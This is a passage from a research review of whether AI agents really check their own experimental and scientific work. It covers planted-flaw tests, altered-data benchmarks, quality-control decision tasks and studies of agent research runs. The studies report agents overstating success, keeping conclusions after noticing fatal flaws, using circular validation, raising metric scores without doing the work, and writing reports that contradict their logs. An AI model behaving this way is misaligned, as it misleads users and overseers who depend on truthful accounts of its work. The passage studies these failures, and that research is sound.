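An invented example shows how this can happen. A theorem says that a continuous function on a closed and bounded interval reaches a maximum. Suppose a proof uses this theorem but assumes only that the interval is bounded. The step is then wrong, because f(x) = x has no maximum on the interval from 0 to 1 when the endpoints are excluded. A model that summarises the step as "since the interval is closed and bounded" has added the missing condition, so its summary describes a valid argument that isn't in the file.

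The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from what it had learned, instead of checking what the author wrote. Similarly, an agent checking an experiment might describe how researchers normally separate training and test data without noticing that the program does something else. In some *Tampered ML* errors, models similarly relied on a false memory of the original paper instead of the proposal they were given.

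Smyth and colleagues present this as an interpretation and don't report how many runs behaved this way. A model could also notice the fault and correct it without mentioning it. The reports that certified the proof make that less likely, because they stated that every step had a justification, and the defective step was the only one in the file without one. A model that had read the step closely enough to repair it should have noticed the missing justification, although it might still have claimed there was one to make the review look thorough.

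A more direct test would be to plant the same kind of fault in well-known arguments and in unfamiliar ones of similar difficulty. If models are recognizing arguments instead of checking them, they should miss more faults in the well-known ones, even though they understand those better.

### Ability when asked and the habit of checking

The instructions in all of these tests prompt the first step, starting a check, and in some they also reveal that there is something to find. On the 896 pairs in *Tampered ML* that at least one of three leading models had failed, Ebadian and colleagues told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one of the designs contained a planted flaw. Both models did better with this hint, and better still when they also knew the type of flaw, but someone running a new experiment has neither hint.

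The audit of AI reviewers similarly shows that Claude Code could do far more checking with its tools than it did when asked only for a review. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any scripts to check the work. With detailed instructions, the same model wrote and ran 21 scripts, and its detection rate for numerical errors rose from 42.2% to 91.1%. The instructions also told it what to look for, so the scripts don't explain the entire gain.

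The results are evidence against the strictest version of the hypothesis that checking stays limited to domains with checkers. They can't distinguish real transfer from a learned habit of looking successful, because either would let a model recognise many flaws when asked.

These tests also concern someone else's work. An agent reviewing its own experiment may accept a justification that it wrote an hour earlier, or may have learned that reports without problems earn higher rewards. But it also has the raw data and can run another test, which the models in *Tampered ML* could not do, so scores on other people's experiments are not a strict upper limit on what an agent could catch in its own. Ebadian and colleagues leave open whether models judge their own designs as reliably as other people's, and whether they make these mistakes when designing experiments themselves.

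## Experiments that change the evidence or hide the success signal

Tests with planted flaws measure whether a model can recognise a problem when asked to look, but not whether its own conclusions depend on its evidence. Researchers can test this by giving an agent an ordinary analysis, changing the data without telling it, and seeing whether its conclusion changes. They can also vary whether success is visible from the work itself.

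### Why one run can't settle the question

Suppose two agents analyse the same dataset, run the same commands, write the same log and give the same correct answer. If the data had supported the opposite answer, only the first agent would have changed its answer. A grader who sees only this one run from each agent has to give both the same mark.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) give a short proof of this. For any log and answer that an agent produces on some data, they construct a second agent that produces the same log and answer on those data but behaves differently on altered data. A score based only on the log, the answer and the official answer therefore can't establish that the answer depended on the data.

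The proof is only about certainty, so a log can still be informative, for example when an agent writes that it is answering from memory. The proof also doesn't show how often agents ignore their data, and measuring that would take an experiment.

### Intact, withdrawn and reversed data

For that experiment, Zhang and Li used BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. The agent receives a study's data files, a short background text and a question. A single statistic computed from the files is enough to answer 22 of the 193 questions. The researchers dropped four of these because the data didn't support the official answer, which left 18.

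They then edited the files in three ways. The first shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed some labels, which left the evidence intact. The second removed the evidence, for example by deleting a gene or a comparison group. The third made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the measurements of two genes. The researchers chose the deciding statistic for each question in advance and recomputed it on every file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also removed clues from the files' metadata, because an agent in an early trial had detected a swap from an old file name.

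Three Claude models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra) each worked on every version three times, with the same prompt and no web access. Biomni, a biomedical agent running on Sonnet 5, did each version once. Every agent had to give an answer and state how far the data supported it.

Zhang and Li score the agents on evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA):

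EGA = P[ a(original) = key, and (a(withdrawn) ≠ a(original) or flag), and a(reversed) = new key ]

Here *a* is the agent's answer on each version of the data, *key* is the official answer, and *new key* is the option that the reversed data support. A flag is an explicit statement that the withdrawn data can't support an answer. A correct answer counts only if the agent also reacts when the data are withdrawn and switches to the new key when they are reversed. An agent that always gives the textbook answer without a flag scores zero, even if it is always correct on the original data. An agent that guesses independently among four options scores about 5% (¼ × ¾ × ¼).

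### The deleted gene

One question asks which gene identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted that gene from the files, Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

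In the reversed version, PECAM1 and PAX7 had swapped measurements, so PAX7 now showed the endothelial pattern. The table shows all 16 runs.

| Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Counts towards EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (3 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a flag | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6-Terra (2 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| All others (11 runs) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

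Every run got the original question right, but only three meet the standard for EGA. The two Terra runs could read the data, since their answers followed the swap. After the gene was deleted, they chose PECAM1, probably by ruling out the other three options, which are well-known markers of other cell types. The Haiku runs also chose PECAM1 after the deletion, but they stated that the data couldn't decide the question, which satisfies the formula.

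Zhang and Li call Opus 5.5's behaviour "noticing without acting". The agent discovered that the evidence was missing but gave the same answer as before.

### Results on all 18 questions

The Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% with only the question and background text. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%, compared with 33% to 39% for the other agents. Shuffling and renaming changed the answers no more often than rerunning the same agent did, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the low evidence-grounded accuracy.

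After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the marks. In 35% of these runs they said that the data couldn't decide the question, but in 84% of those cases they still chose the original answer. They therefore explicitly noticed the problem without acting on it in about 29% of the runs on withdrawn data. The true share is probably higher, because Opus 5.5 rated the data in the PECAM1 case as partially supporting its answer, which doesn't count as saying that the data couldn't decide the question.

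When the data pointed to a different option, the agents switched to it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In most of the runs where they kept it, they didn't mention a conflict. But they did show signs of doubt, claiming full support from the data in only 13% of these runs, compared with 84% of the runs where they switched.

The withdrawn data mainly test the last of the four steps of a check. An agent that looks up a deleted gene finds that it is missing without having to think of a special check. Agents differ in whether they then change or qualify their answer. The reversed data also test recognition, because nothing is missing and the agent has to take an unexpected number seriously.

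### Knowledge that competes with the data

An agent might keep its answer because it can't analyse the data well or because it relies on prior assumptions about the answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the tasks with a meaningless identifier, in both the data and the text. The measurements stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use prior knowledge of the genes. The table shows percentages for the Claude agents on these tasks.

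| Measure | Real gene names | Hidden gene names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Correct with the original data | 94 | 91 |
| Follows reversed evidence | 58 | 93 |
| Marks earned after withdrawal | 79 | 52 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

The agents could read the data, and they mostly followed it when they had no remembered answer to fall back on. This is evidence against the hypothesis that careful analysis stays limited to domains with checkers, since no checker told the agents whether their reading was right. It also suggests that a new experiment may be easier in one respect than a textbook biology question, because the answer isn't in the model's training data. But a researcher's agent usually has some expectation about the result, which might draw it away from the evidence as a remembered answer would.

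One result fits less well with the explanation that prior knowledge competes with the data. If it does, agents should follow reversals less often on questions they can answer from memory, but they followed them in 62% of runs where they had answered correctly without data and in 57% of the others. Hiding the gene names is the stronger test because it changes what the agent knows while keeping the question the same, but it also removes any reason to suspect that someone has mislabelled a gene.

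That suspicion is sometimes justified. In one reversed file, the researchers moved the measurements of RHO, the gene for a pigment in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Sonnet 5 found the gene most active in cones, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods. It was right to distrust the column, and a careful biologist might have given the same answer. EGA still counts the run as a failure, even though the agent disclosed its reasoning. Zhang and Li object that agents apply this scepticism selectively, to evidence that contradicts the expected answer. They also found that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often (67%). Justified suspicion therefore explains some of the failures but probably not most of them.

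The researchers also tested the agents on four genetics problems from GeneBench-Pro, which uses synthetic data, so the agents had little to recall from memory. The Claude agents' answers changed with the data in the expected way 53% of the time. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so the agents followed the evidence about as well as they could, given how much their analysis varied between runs. When the researchers scrambled the genotypes in one problem, the agents reported an effect near zero without mentioning that the signal was gone. That may be a reasonable report, because scrambled data can look like data from an experiment with no effect.

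### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

An agent that must choose one of four options can't easily express that none of them has support, so Zhang and Li repeated the test with a fifth option, that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data, but they chose it in 57% of the runs on withdrawn data, and their marks on the withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. So the answer format caused much of the agents' failure to act on problems they had noticed. An agent writing a research report can qualify its conclusion freely, and this test doesn't measure how often agents fail to do so in full research runs. The fifth option is also a hint that the data might be insufficient, which an agent wouldn't get in its own research.

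The option helped little on reversed data. The agents chose it in only 6% of runs, which makes sense because those data do support an answer.

Eighteen questions are also a small sample. Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence 59% of the time, with a 95% interval of 39% to 80%. Two of the questions allow a second defensible analysis, although removing them changes the main results only slightly. The ranking of the models is even less certain. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest accuracy but the highest EGA (56%), partly because it sometimes switched to another unsupported answer after the evidence disappeared. Under a stricter version of EGA that requires a flag, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

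Neither the benchmark's scoring nor a language model judge reading the log could identify which agents had analysed the data and which had remembered the answer. On reversed data, a run that followed the evidence had only about a 12% chance of getting a higher score from the judge than one that didn't, counting ties as half. Both graders used the original official answer and had no information about the edits. In ordinary training the data would be unedited, so an agent that analyses them and one that remembers the answer would both earn full reward. That reward would not favour analysis, and remembering takes less work.

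### Evidence that tells the agent to stop

In the gene tasks, agents had to choose between answers, but sometimes the right response to the evidence is to abandon an analysis. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 97 tasks based on Lean Six Sigma, a method for improving industrial processes. The method's rules specify which checks must pass before an analysis is valid.

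For example, a factory may want to know how well a process keeps a part within its size limits. A common measure is the capability index:

Cpk = min(upper limit − mean, mean − lower limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

With invented limits of 9 and 11 millimetres, a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the index is 1 / 0.75, or about 1.33, which many factories would accept. But if the machine drifted while the workers were collecting the sample, the mean and standard deviation don't describe a stable process, and the index can't predict the next batch. The analyst therefore has to look first at a control chart, which plots the measurements over time. If the chart shows instability, the analyst should look for the cause and not calculate the index. By another rule, the measuring instrument fails if it accounts for more than 30% of the variation in the study or can distinguish fewer than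 five categories of part.

The agents weren't told which check would fail. For each of 40 decision points, Peng and colleagues generated one dataset that allowed the next analysis and another that ruled it out. An agent that always continued would be right on all of the first kind and none of the second, and one that always stopped would do the reverse. Thirteen models chose the right route 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or taken another route.

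The researchers then looked at what the agents knew before each of the 548 wrong decisions of the second kind.

| What the agent had | Errors |
|---|---|
| A correct check result that ruled out the route it took | 201 |
| A wrong result | 111 |
| A result that implied the other route | 101 |
| No result, because it never ran the check | 82 |
| No reported result | 51 |
| A result that the scorer couldn't verify | 2 |

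In the four-step breakdown, the 82 errors without a check are failures to start one. In the 201 errors in the first row, the agent failed at a later step, after running a suitable check and getting the right number. In 174 of these, the failed check appears in the log before the analysis it ruled out. Even after reporting a correct result, agents took the right route in only 71 of 272 decisions (26%).

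However, an agent can correctly calculate that an instrument accounts for 35% of the variation without realising that this disqualifies it. In a follow-up on 32 tasks, Peng and colleagues stated the rules in the instructions. DeepSeek-v4-pro then made the right choice in 44% of the cases where it should have stopped or changed course, a gain of 25 points, with almost no loss in the cases where it should have continued. Its errors therefore came partly from not knowing or not applying the rules. GPT-6 Astra gained only 12 points, which could be chance, and became 42 points worse at continuing when it should.

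### Running an invalid analysis and believing it

The 19% figure overstates how often the agents reached false conclusions. The scorer counts an error whenever an agent runs a ruled-out analysis, even if the agent reports that the result is invalid. Computing the capability index out of curiosity does no harm if the analyst then discards it.

To measure the harm, the researchers had certified quality-improvement experts review 60 decisions by 11 of the models, without telling them which model made each one. The experts examined 32 cases in which the agent had taken the wrong route after a failed check. In 17 of them, the report contained a forbidden conclusion or recommended a ruled-out action. In the other 15, it left out the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. After weighting the sample to match all the decisions, Peng and colleagues estimate that reports relied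 on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). Judged by their reports, the agents were right about 50% of the time in these cases and 75% of the time when the checks had passed. This 25-point gap is much smaller than the 73-point gap found when the agents were judged by which analyses they ran.

This is still the clearest experimental evidence for the hypothesis that models transfer the practice of running checks to experimental work without the results affecting their conclusions. The agents ran the required checks, often correctly, but ignored the findings in about half of the reports. It is less clear that they were trying to look successful. At two decision points, the agent could finish after a successful confirmation, but in 23 of 39 cases it still ran the analysis meant for a failed one. An agent that wanted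 to appear successful would have little reason to do this. It looks more like a habit of running every analysis that might be relevant, and the instructions listed 50 methods.

Peng and colleagues also tried telling the agents that justified stopping counted as completing the task and that invalid continuation earned no credit. This is close to the test suggested earlier for separating reward-seeking from fixed habit. GPT-6 Astra's rate of right decisions after failed checks rose from 23% to 79%. A model that pursues credit would respond this way, but so would an obedient model that had misunderstood the task. Astra's rate of continuing when it should fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-v4-pro didn't change at all, and 12 of the 13 models stayed below 50%, so seeking credit for finishing can't fully explain most models' behavior.

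The results were much better on 16 life-science tasks. These covered RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity, and genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic variants linked to a disease. With instructions that stated the rules and their consequences, three OpenAI models made the right choice in 62 of the 72 decisions where they should have stopped. Nine of the ten errors again followed a correct check. When the researchers kept the thresholds but removed the consequences, the number of right decisions on the models' first attempts fell from 20 to 17 out of 24.

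All of that net loss came from the association studies, especially the check for ancestry differences between patients and healthy people, a common confound. On that check, the models went from four right decisions out of six to none. These numbers are tiny, and Peng and colleagues point out that the life-science tasks differ from the industrial ones in several ways. But the results suggest that agents act on a failed check more reliably when the instructions explain what the failure means. In an open-ended experiment, the agent would have to work that out for itself.

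### Hiding whether the work succeeded

The agents in these two studies could get the relevant evidence from their data. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) examined what happens when an agent cannot get that evidence. The agent repeatedly edited the sign-up pages of a web application to attract more sign-ups. A simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features of the pages, such as text length and the number of steps. The agent could not access the simulator or measure the effect of its edits.

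After each edit, a gate decided whether to keep the change or restore the previous version. The first gate relied on the agent's own claim. The second was a stronger model that read the pages, the changes and its own past verdicts, and was prompted to demand evidence and reject by default. The third used the simulator's result and accepted only real improvements, so its error rate was zero by design.

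| Gate | Harmful edits accepted | Improvements accepted | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 100% | 100% | 76.7 |
| Separate judge | 40% | 63% | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0% | 100% | 113.0 |

The pages started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups, and every version improved at first because the agent quickly found some obvious changes. In one run under the first gate, three good edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a line about other customers, an email box and a testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. It claimed that every one of these edits was an improvement, as it did in all 54 cycles of the experiment, although 56% of the edits didn't increase sign-ups.

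These percentages come from only 18 edits per gate, in three runs of six. The published rates imply that the judge accepted four of ten harmful edits and rejected three of eight improvements. One more mistake on a harmful edit would have raised the 40% to 50%. Park and Choi call the experiment a pilot. They used one agent model and one stronger judge but name neither, so other researchers can't tell how current the models were.

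In a second task, anyone could check success by reading the pages, which needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same judge made no errors on this task. Under the first gate, half of the accepted edits still brought no improvement.

The comparison supports Park and Choi's conclusion that a judge needs access to the relevant evidence and that a cleverer judge can't make up for its absence. It doesn't show that the judge lacked skill in checking, because the judge could calculate the length of a page but couldn't know how much the simulator would penalise that length. Human experts have the same difficulty. Park and Choi cite reports that about two-thirds of the website changes that experts find plausible don't help when companies test them on users. One of the judge's supposed errors was sensible. It rejected an edit that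 removed email verification, on the grounds that the change would attract unverified sign-ups, but the simulator counted those sign-ups as an improvement.

The judge succeeded only when it could see the success criterion. This result can't tell us whether checking stays limited to domains with checkers, because even a perfect reviewer with the same information would have failed on the first task. The experiment isolates the second step, choosing a check that could fail, by removing every such check. In research, an agent likewise can't make up for a missing measurement by rereading its own report.

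The agent's own verdict failed, but the experiment didn't test whether the agent could have verified its work if asked. The first gate accepted an edit whenever the agent had changed a file and given a reason, and nobody asked the agent to compare the edit with the requirements. The agent also had to keep editing for six cycles, even if the pages already met every requirement. On the second task, the accepted edits that brought no improvement were mostly small wording changes made after the work was complete. The agent's claims of progress were therefore uninformative in this setting.

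### Reasoning models compared with other models

None of these experiments compares models with and without reasoning training. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) attempted a rough comparison on an open-ended writing task. They asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have an intuitive but wrong answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

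Each model wrote four items per session. Three language models then graded each item on clarity, difficulty, originality and whether it had both a tempting wrong answer and a single right one. For every item that failed, the model had to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again. Since the model knew which items had failed, the researchers had supplied the first two steps of a check and part of the third. The test mostly measured whether the model could identify the specific fault and correct it.

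The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. When a second attempt failed, it had the same type of fault as the first in about 85% of cases, but a few types of fault were so common that chance alone would have produced a repeat rate of about 75%. A simple instruction to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice, so some of the improvement came from having another attempt.

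In one example, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It wrote that the riddle was not part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, although it is one of the test's best-known items, and chose it again on the second attempt with the same justification. The model mentioned the right rule but did not check the riddle against it, which fits the hypothesis that the form of checking transfers without its effect.

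In a less open version of the task, the models could adapt existing trick questions. Reflection raised the share of valid items by 31 percentage points in this version, compared with 11 points when the models had to invent the items. Correction therefore worked better when the models had something to start from, although the two versions also had different rules about originality.

Weatherhead and colleagues report that reflection helped the five reasoning models less than the three other models, raising the share of valid items by an average of 0.036 compared with 0.111. These figures conflict with their other results, because two groups with gains that small can't produce the overall gain of 0.21, and the published averages for the individual models imply a gain of about 0.22 in both groups. The data therefore show neither an advantage nor a disadvantage for reasoning models. The grading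 is also uncertain, because the language models' verdicts agreed only moderately with human reviewers'.

Even a reliable tie would be weak evidence about RLVR, because the two groups differed in more than their reasoning training. Newer models have also outperformed all eight.

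## Observation of agents carrying out open-ended research

In the planted-flaw and altered-data experiments, researchers decided beforehand what would be wrong and looked for one reaction. In an observational study, they give an agent a whole research project, save everything it writes and runs, and search the record for checks, mistakes and changes of mind. This is closer to how people use agents. But nobody knows in advance where the work will go wrong, so the findings depend on how well the reviewer, usually another language model, can read the record.

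### Diagnosing a flaw and keeping the conclusion

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 published papers from seven scientific fields into research tasks. The agent received the earlier findings and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's conclusions. In 70 of the tasks, which the researchers call open-ended, the agent gets no feedback from the environment on whether it is getting closer to an answer. The other 30 come with a metric or a best known result to beat. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, producing 800 runs that averaged 92 steps. In each run the agent had to plan a study, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review its own work.

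An automated judge then searched each run for 45 kinds of failure. In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), it found that the agent had identified a severe flaw during its review and still delivered the original conclusion. This was the most common failure. Zhang and Li also saw agents notice a problem without acting on it when they deleted genes from the data files, but those agents had to choose one of four answers, whereas the agents here wrote free text and could have qualified their conclusions.

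In one run, an agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than an LSTM, a type of neural network. It reported that the simple model beat the LSTM by 22.4%. But the LSTM explained only 7.6% of the variation in the load, barely better than always predicting the average. The agent wrote in its review that the LSTM baseline was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable". The abstract still opens with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the LSTM, or adding the simple forecast the agent called for in its review, would have taken about one line of code.

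Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in a chemistry task about how strongly a system favours one mirror-image form of a molecule. It reported a robust preference of about 2.0 kcal/mol, compared with exactly 0.0 in a control. In its review, it noted that the control could only return zero because it used two identical sets of molecular poses, and that single estimates varied by about 9 kcal/mol. It left both points out of its conclusion. The run received the benchmark's maximum outcome score of 1.0, so training on such scores would have rewarded the report as it stood.

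Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, observed the same pattern in longer runs. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage to write a paper, and was told to obtain AI reviews along the way. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the same objections that the original authors later made when they rejected both of the agents' papers, grading them 2 and 1 out of 6.

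The agents responded to these reviews mainly by adding caveats. A caveat changes the claim, so they carried out part of the fourth step of a check. But they had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings, and the reviews called for better experiments. The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had their own preferred approach to each question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

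An agent might leave a known flaw alone because it is short of time or money, especially if it reviews its work last. Fei and colleagues set fixed limits on both time and tokens, so they can't rule this out. Such a shortage doesn't explain what Kirgis and colleagues saw, since both of their main runs ended with hours left and less than half of the model-usage budget spent.

### What the 82.5% figure measures

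Parts of the study's design push this figure up. The agents had to review their work, and the output form included a field for the weakest point. An agent that has to name a weakest point will nearly always find one, so the figure is weak evidence of whether agents look for flaws unprompted. The judge, Claude Opus 5, was also told to describe 25 to 40 separate issues per run, and a program sent back analyses that covered too little. The average run received 16 of the 45 failure labels.

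Other instructions made careless accusations less likely. The judge had to cite evidence for every issue, such as a line number or an exact value, consider a charitable reading, and list the run's strengths. It could also open the agent's files and rerun code.

To validate the labels, three experts examined 50 of the runs. They refined the categories over five rounds, until their agreement reached 0.85 on a measure called Cohen's kappa:

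kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.75. About 85% of the judge's labels matched the experts' labels, and the judge reproduced about 81% of the labels that the experts assigned.

Those are averages over all 45 failures, and Fei and colleagues don't give separate figures for each. They are less confident in the group of labels that includes uncorrected flaws, because deciding how well an agent assessed its own work takes more judgement than seeing that a report contradicts a file. At the average precision, about 564 of the 660 labels would be right, but the precision for this label could be considerably higher or lower.

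There is also no corresponding label for flaws that agents notice and repair. A run in which the agent notices ten severe flaws and repairs nine gets the same label as a run in which the agent notices one and repairs none. The figure is therefore the share of runs in which the agent didn't act on at least one known flaw, not the share of known flaws that agents ignored. Luo and colleagues came closer to measuring the latter in terminal agents, because they had an official test for every task.

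Fei and colleagues rule out comparing tasks that have a metric with tasks that don't, the contrast that matters most for transfer, because the two sets differ in other ways. The metric tasks concentrate in fields where a reference score is available, and all of them involve improving or correcting a method or extending work to new conditions. Only the open-ended set includes tasks such as explaining a mechanism or reconciling conflicting findings. Any difference in failure rates could therefore come from the field or the kind of question rather than the presence of a metric.

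The 82.5% figure pools both sets of runs, but it still implies a minimum rate for the open-ended ones. Of the 800 runs, 560 were open-ended, and the judge found no uncorrected flaws in only 140 of the 800. Even if all 140 were open-ended, the judge would have found uncorrected flaws in 420 of the 560 open-ended runs, or 75%.

### Failures before the last step

Many of these runs also went wrong at an earlier step. One agent never started its review. When it delivered its work, the field for the weakest point still held a note that it would fill this in later.

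Other agents chose checks that couldn't fail. In one chemistry run, the agent adjusted six parameters until its model matched four published decomposition temperatures. It then reported that the model reproduced those temperatures to within about 0.1 degrees and presented this as the discovery of a mechanism. The judge found circular validation or similar shortcuts in 69% of runs. On tasks with a metric, some agents also raised their scores without doing the work the metric was supposed to measure.

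In one run, an agent estimating the body's time of day from gene activity failed to recognize a likely bug. Its version of a published method gave practically the same time for every sample and was right 16.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Such a result typically indicates a broken program, but the agent concluded that the method must depend on features of real biological data that its artificial data lacked.

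An agent could recognise one flaw and miss another in the same run. The judge found that 660 of the 800 runs contained a flaw the agent knew about but did not correct, and that the final review missed a fatal error in 502. At least 362 runs therefore had both problems (660 + 502 − 800). The judge thought that the agent had criticised something sound in only three runs. An agent's criticism of its own work was therefore usually worth taking seriously, but a review that found no flaws was much weaker evidence that the work was sound.

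### Reports that contradict the records

According to the judge, the code in 72.1% of runs differed fundamentally from the method the agent claimed to use, and 60.5% of runs included claims that the agent's code and logs didn't support. An agent could find both kinds of mistake without scientific judgement by comparing its report with its own files. Fei and colleagues therefore doubt that stronger models alone will eliminate unsupported claims. They think the agents are already able to make this comparison, but nothing in the system requires them to.

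Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models in *Into the Unknown*, and their results suggest that this view may be too pessimistic. They asked scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to help define what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Nine agents attempted every project without a time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess its own submission. They repeated this up to five times, or until the agent judged the work complete.

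Each submission had to meet three sets of conditions, which covered its integrity, its completeness and whether it reached the scientist's standard. One integrity condition, for example, was that every number in the paper came from a recorded run. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity. The most common reasons were claims of work the agent had never done, differences between the paper and its code or protocol, and numbers that contradicted the logs.

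The task description stated all the conditions, so the agents knew the rules. But failing one item meant failing the whole integrity test. An agent can therefore do well on most items and still fail overall, as with full repairs in *BuggyMLE*. Failing the test doesn't imply that an agent meant to deceive, since it can lose track of what it has run.

Failure rates also varied widely between agents. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity test on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed. All nine had the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain GPT-6-Astra's lead.

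However, the judge was GPT-6-Astra itself. A model that misses a mismatch while writing a paper may miss it again while grading, and it may also find its own documentation style easier to follow. The researchers had it grade each item four times, which reduces random variation but can't remove a consistent bias. The study by Fei and colleagues has a milder version of this problem, because a Claude model judged runs by two other Claude models. A second judge from another developer could show how much of GPT-6-Astra's lead comes from grading its own work.

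Lee and colleagues list "lenient self-verification" among the weaknesses that recur in the logs. An agent's check can pass and still mislead. In an invented example, an agent plans 50 simulations, finishes 38, and writes a script that compares every number in its results table with the log. All 38 results match. The script never compares the log with the plan, so it can't detect the 12 missing simulations, and the paper may still describe a study of 50.

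Software developers encounter false reports in everyday work too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations in which a user challenged a coding agent's report and the agent admitted it was wrong. In one, a user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code and said the tables would now exist in time, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after the user complained. Its routine was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

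The researchers could classify 339 such claims by comparing them with the agents' records, and 69.3% of these overstated success. This collection can't show how common false reports are, because it leaves out mistakes that no user noticed and disputes in which the agent maintained its claim. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 435 reports and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or didn't support. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels.

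The log of an agent's work often contains enough to expose an unfaithful claim in its report. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the preceding log and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It scored about 80% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. As with Greenblatt's dataset, asking directly revealed problems that the original report had left out, although Yang and colleagues asked a separate model.

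Software is also one of the domains where automatic checkers are most common, so unsupported reports are not limited to open-ended research. This fits the incentives in training, because the tests that determine the reward in RLVR on code don't cover the agent's description of what it did. A model may therefore learn to test its program carefully without learning to check what it says about the program.

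### Evidence use in well-defined and open tasks

A finished report shows little about how the agent used evidence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied this using more than 25,000 runs by three models in two harnesses, across eight scientific domains. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the agents' traces as, for example, hypotheses, evidence, tests or changes of belief, and mark which steps drew on which. They then searched the resulting networks for patterns.

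In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of traces.

Agents revised a belief after a refutation in 26% of traces. That is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it doesn't measure how often agents accepted refutations. No belief changed in 71% of traces. In the other 29%, agents usually seem to have changed their minds because of contrary evidence.

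Evidence went unused at different rates in the three groups of tasks.

| Kind of task | Examples | Traces with unused evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a known workflow | Simulating molecules, training a model to predict properties | 82% |
| Planning | Finding a route to synthesise a molecule | 66% |
| Testing hypotheses | Identifying ions in a sample, working out a hidden circuit | 60% |

Agents left evidence unused most often in the workflow tasks, which have clear procedures and resemble the coding work on which developers train reasoning models. We would expect the opposite order if agents checked more carefully on well-defined tasks.

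One possible reason is that unused evidence does less harm in a workflow. When a simulation step finishes normally, the agent may not need to respond to its output, and the leading agents came close to the maximum score on some of these tasks. The number of results may also matter, since runs with more of them will look worse if one unused result is enough to mark a trace. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 10% chance of overlooking each result would overlook at least one in 61% of runs with nine results and in 81% of runs with sixteen. Untested hypotheses, by contrast, were more common on the hypothesis-testing tasks, appearing in 63% of traces compared with 53% overall. The results therefore don't establish that agents check more carefully in open inquiry, but they are evidence against a simple division between careful work on defined tasks and careless work elsewhere.

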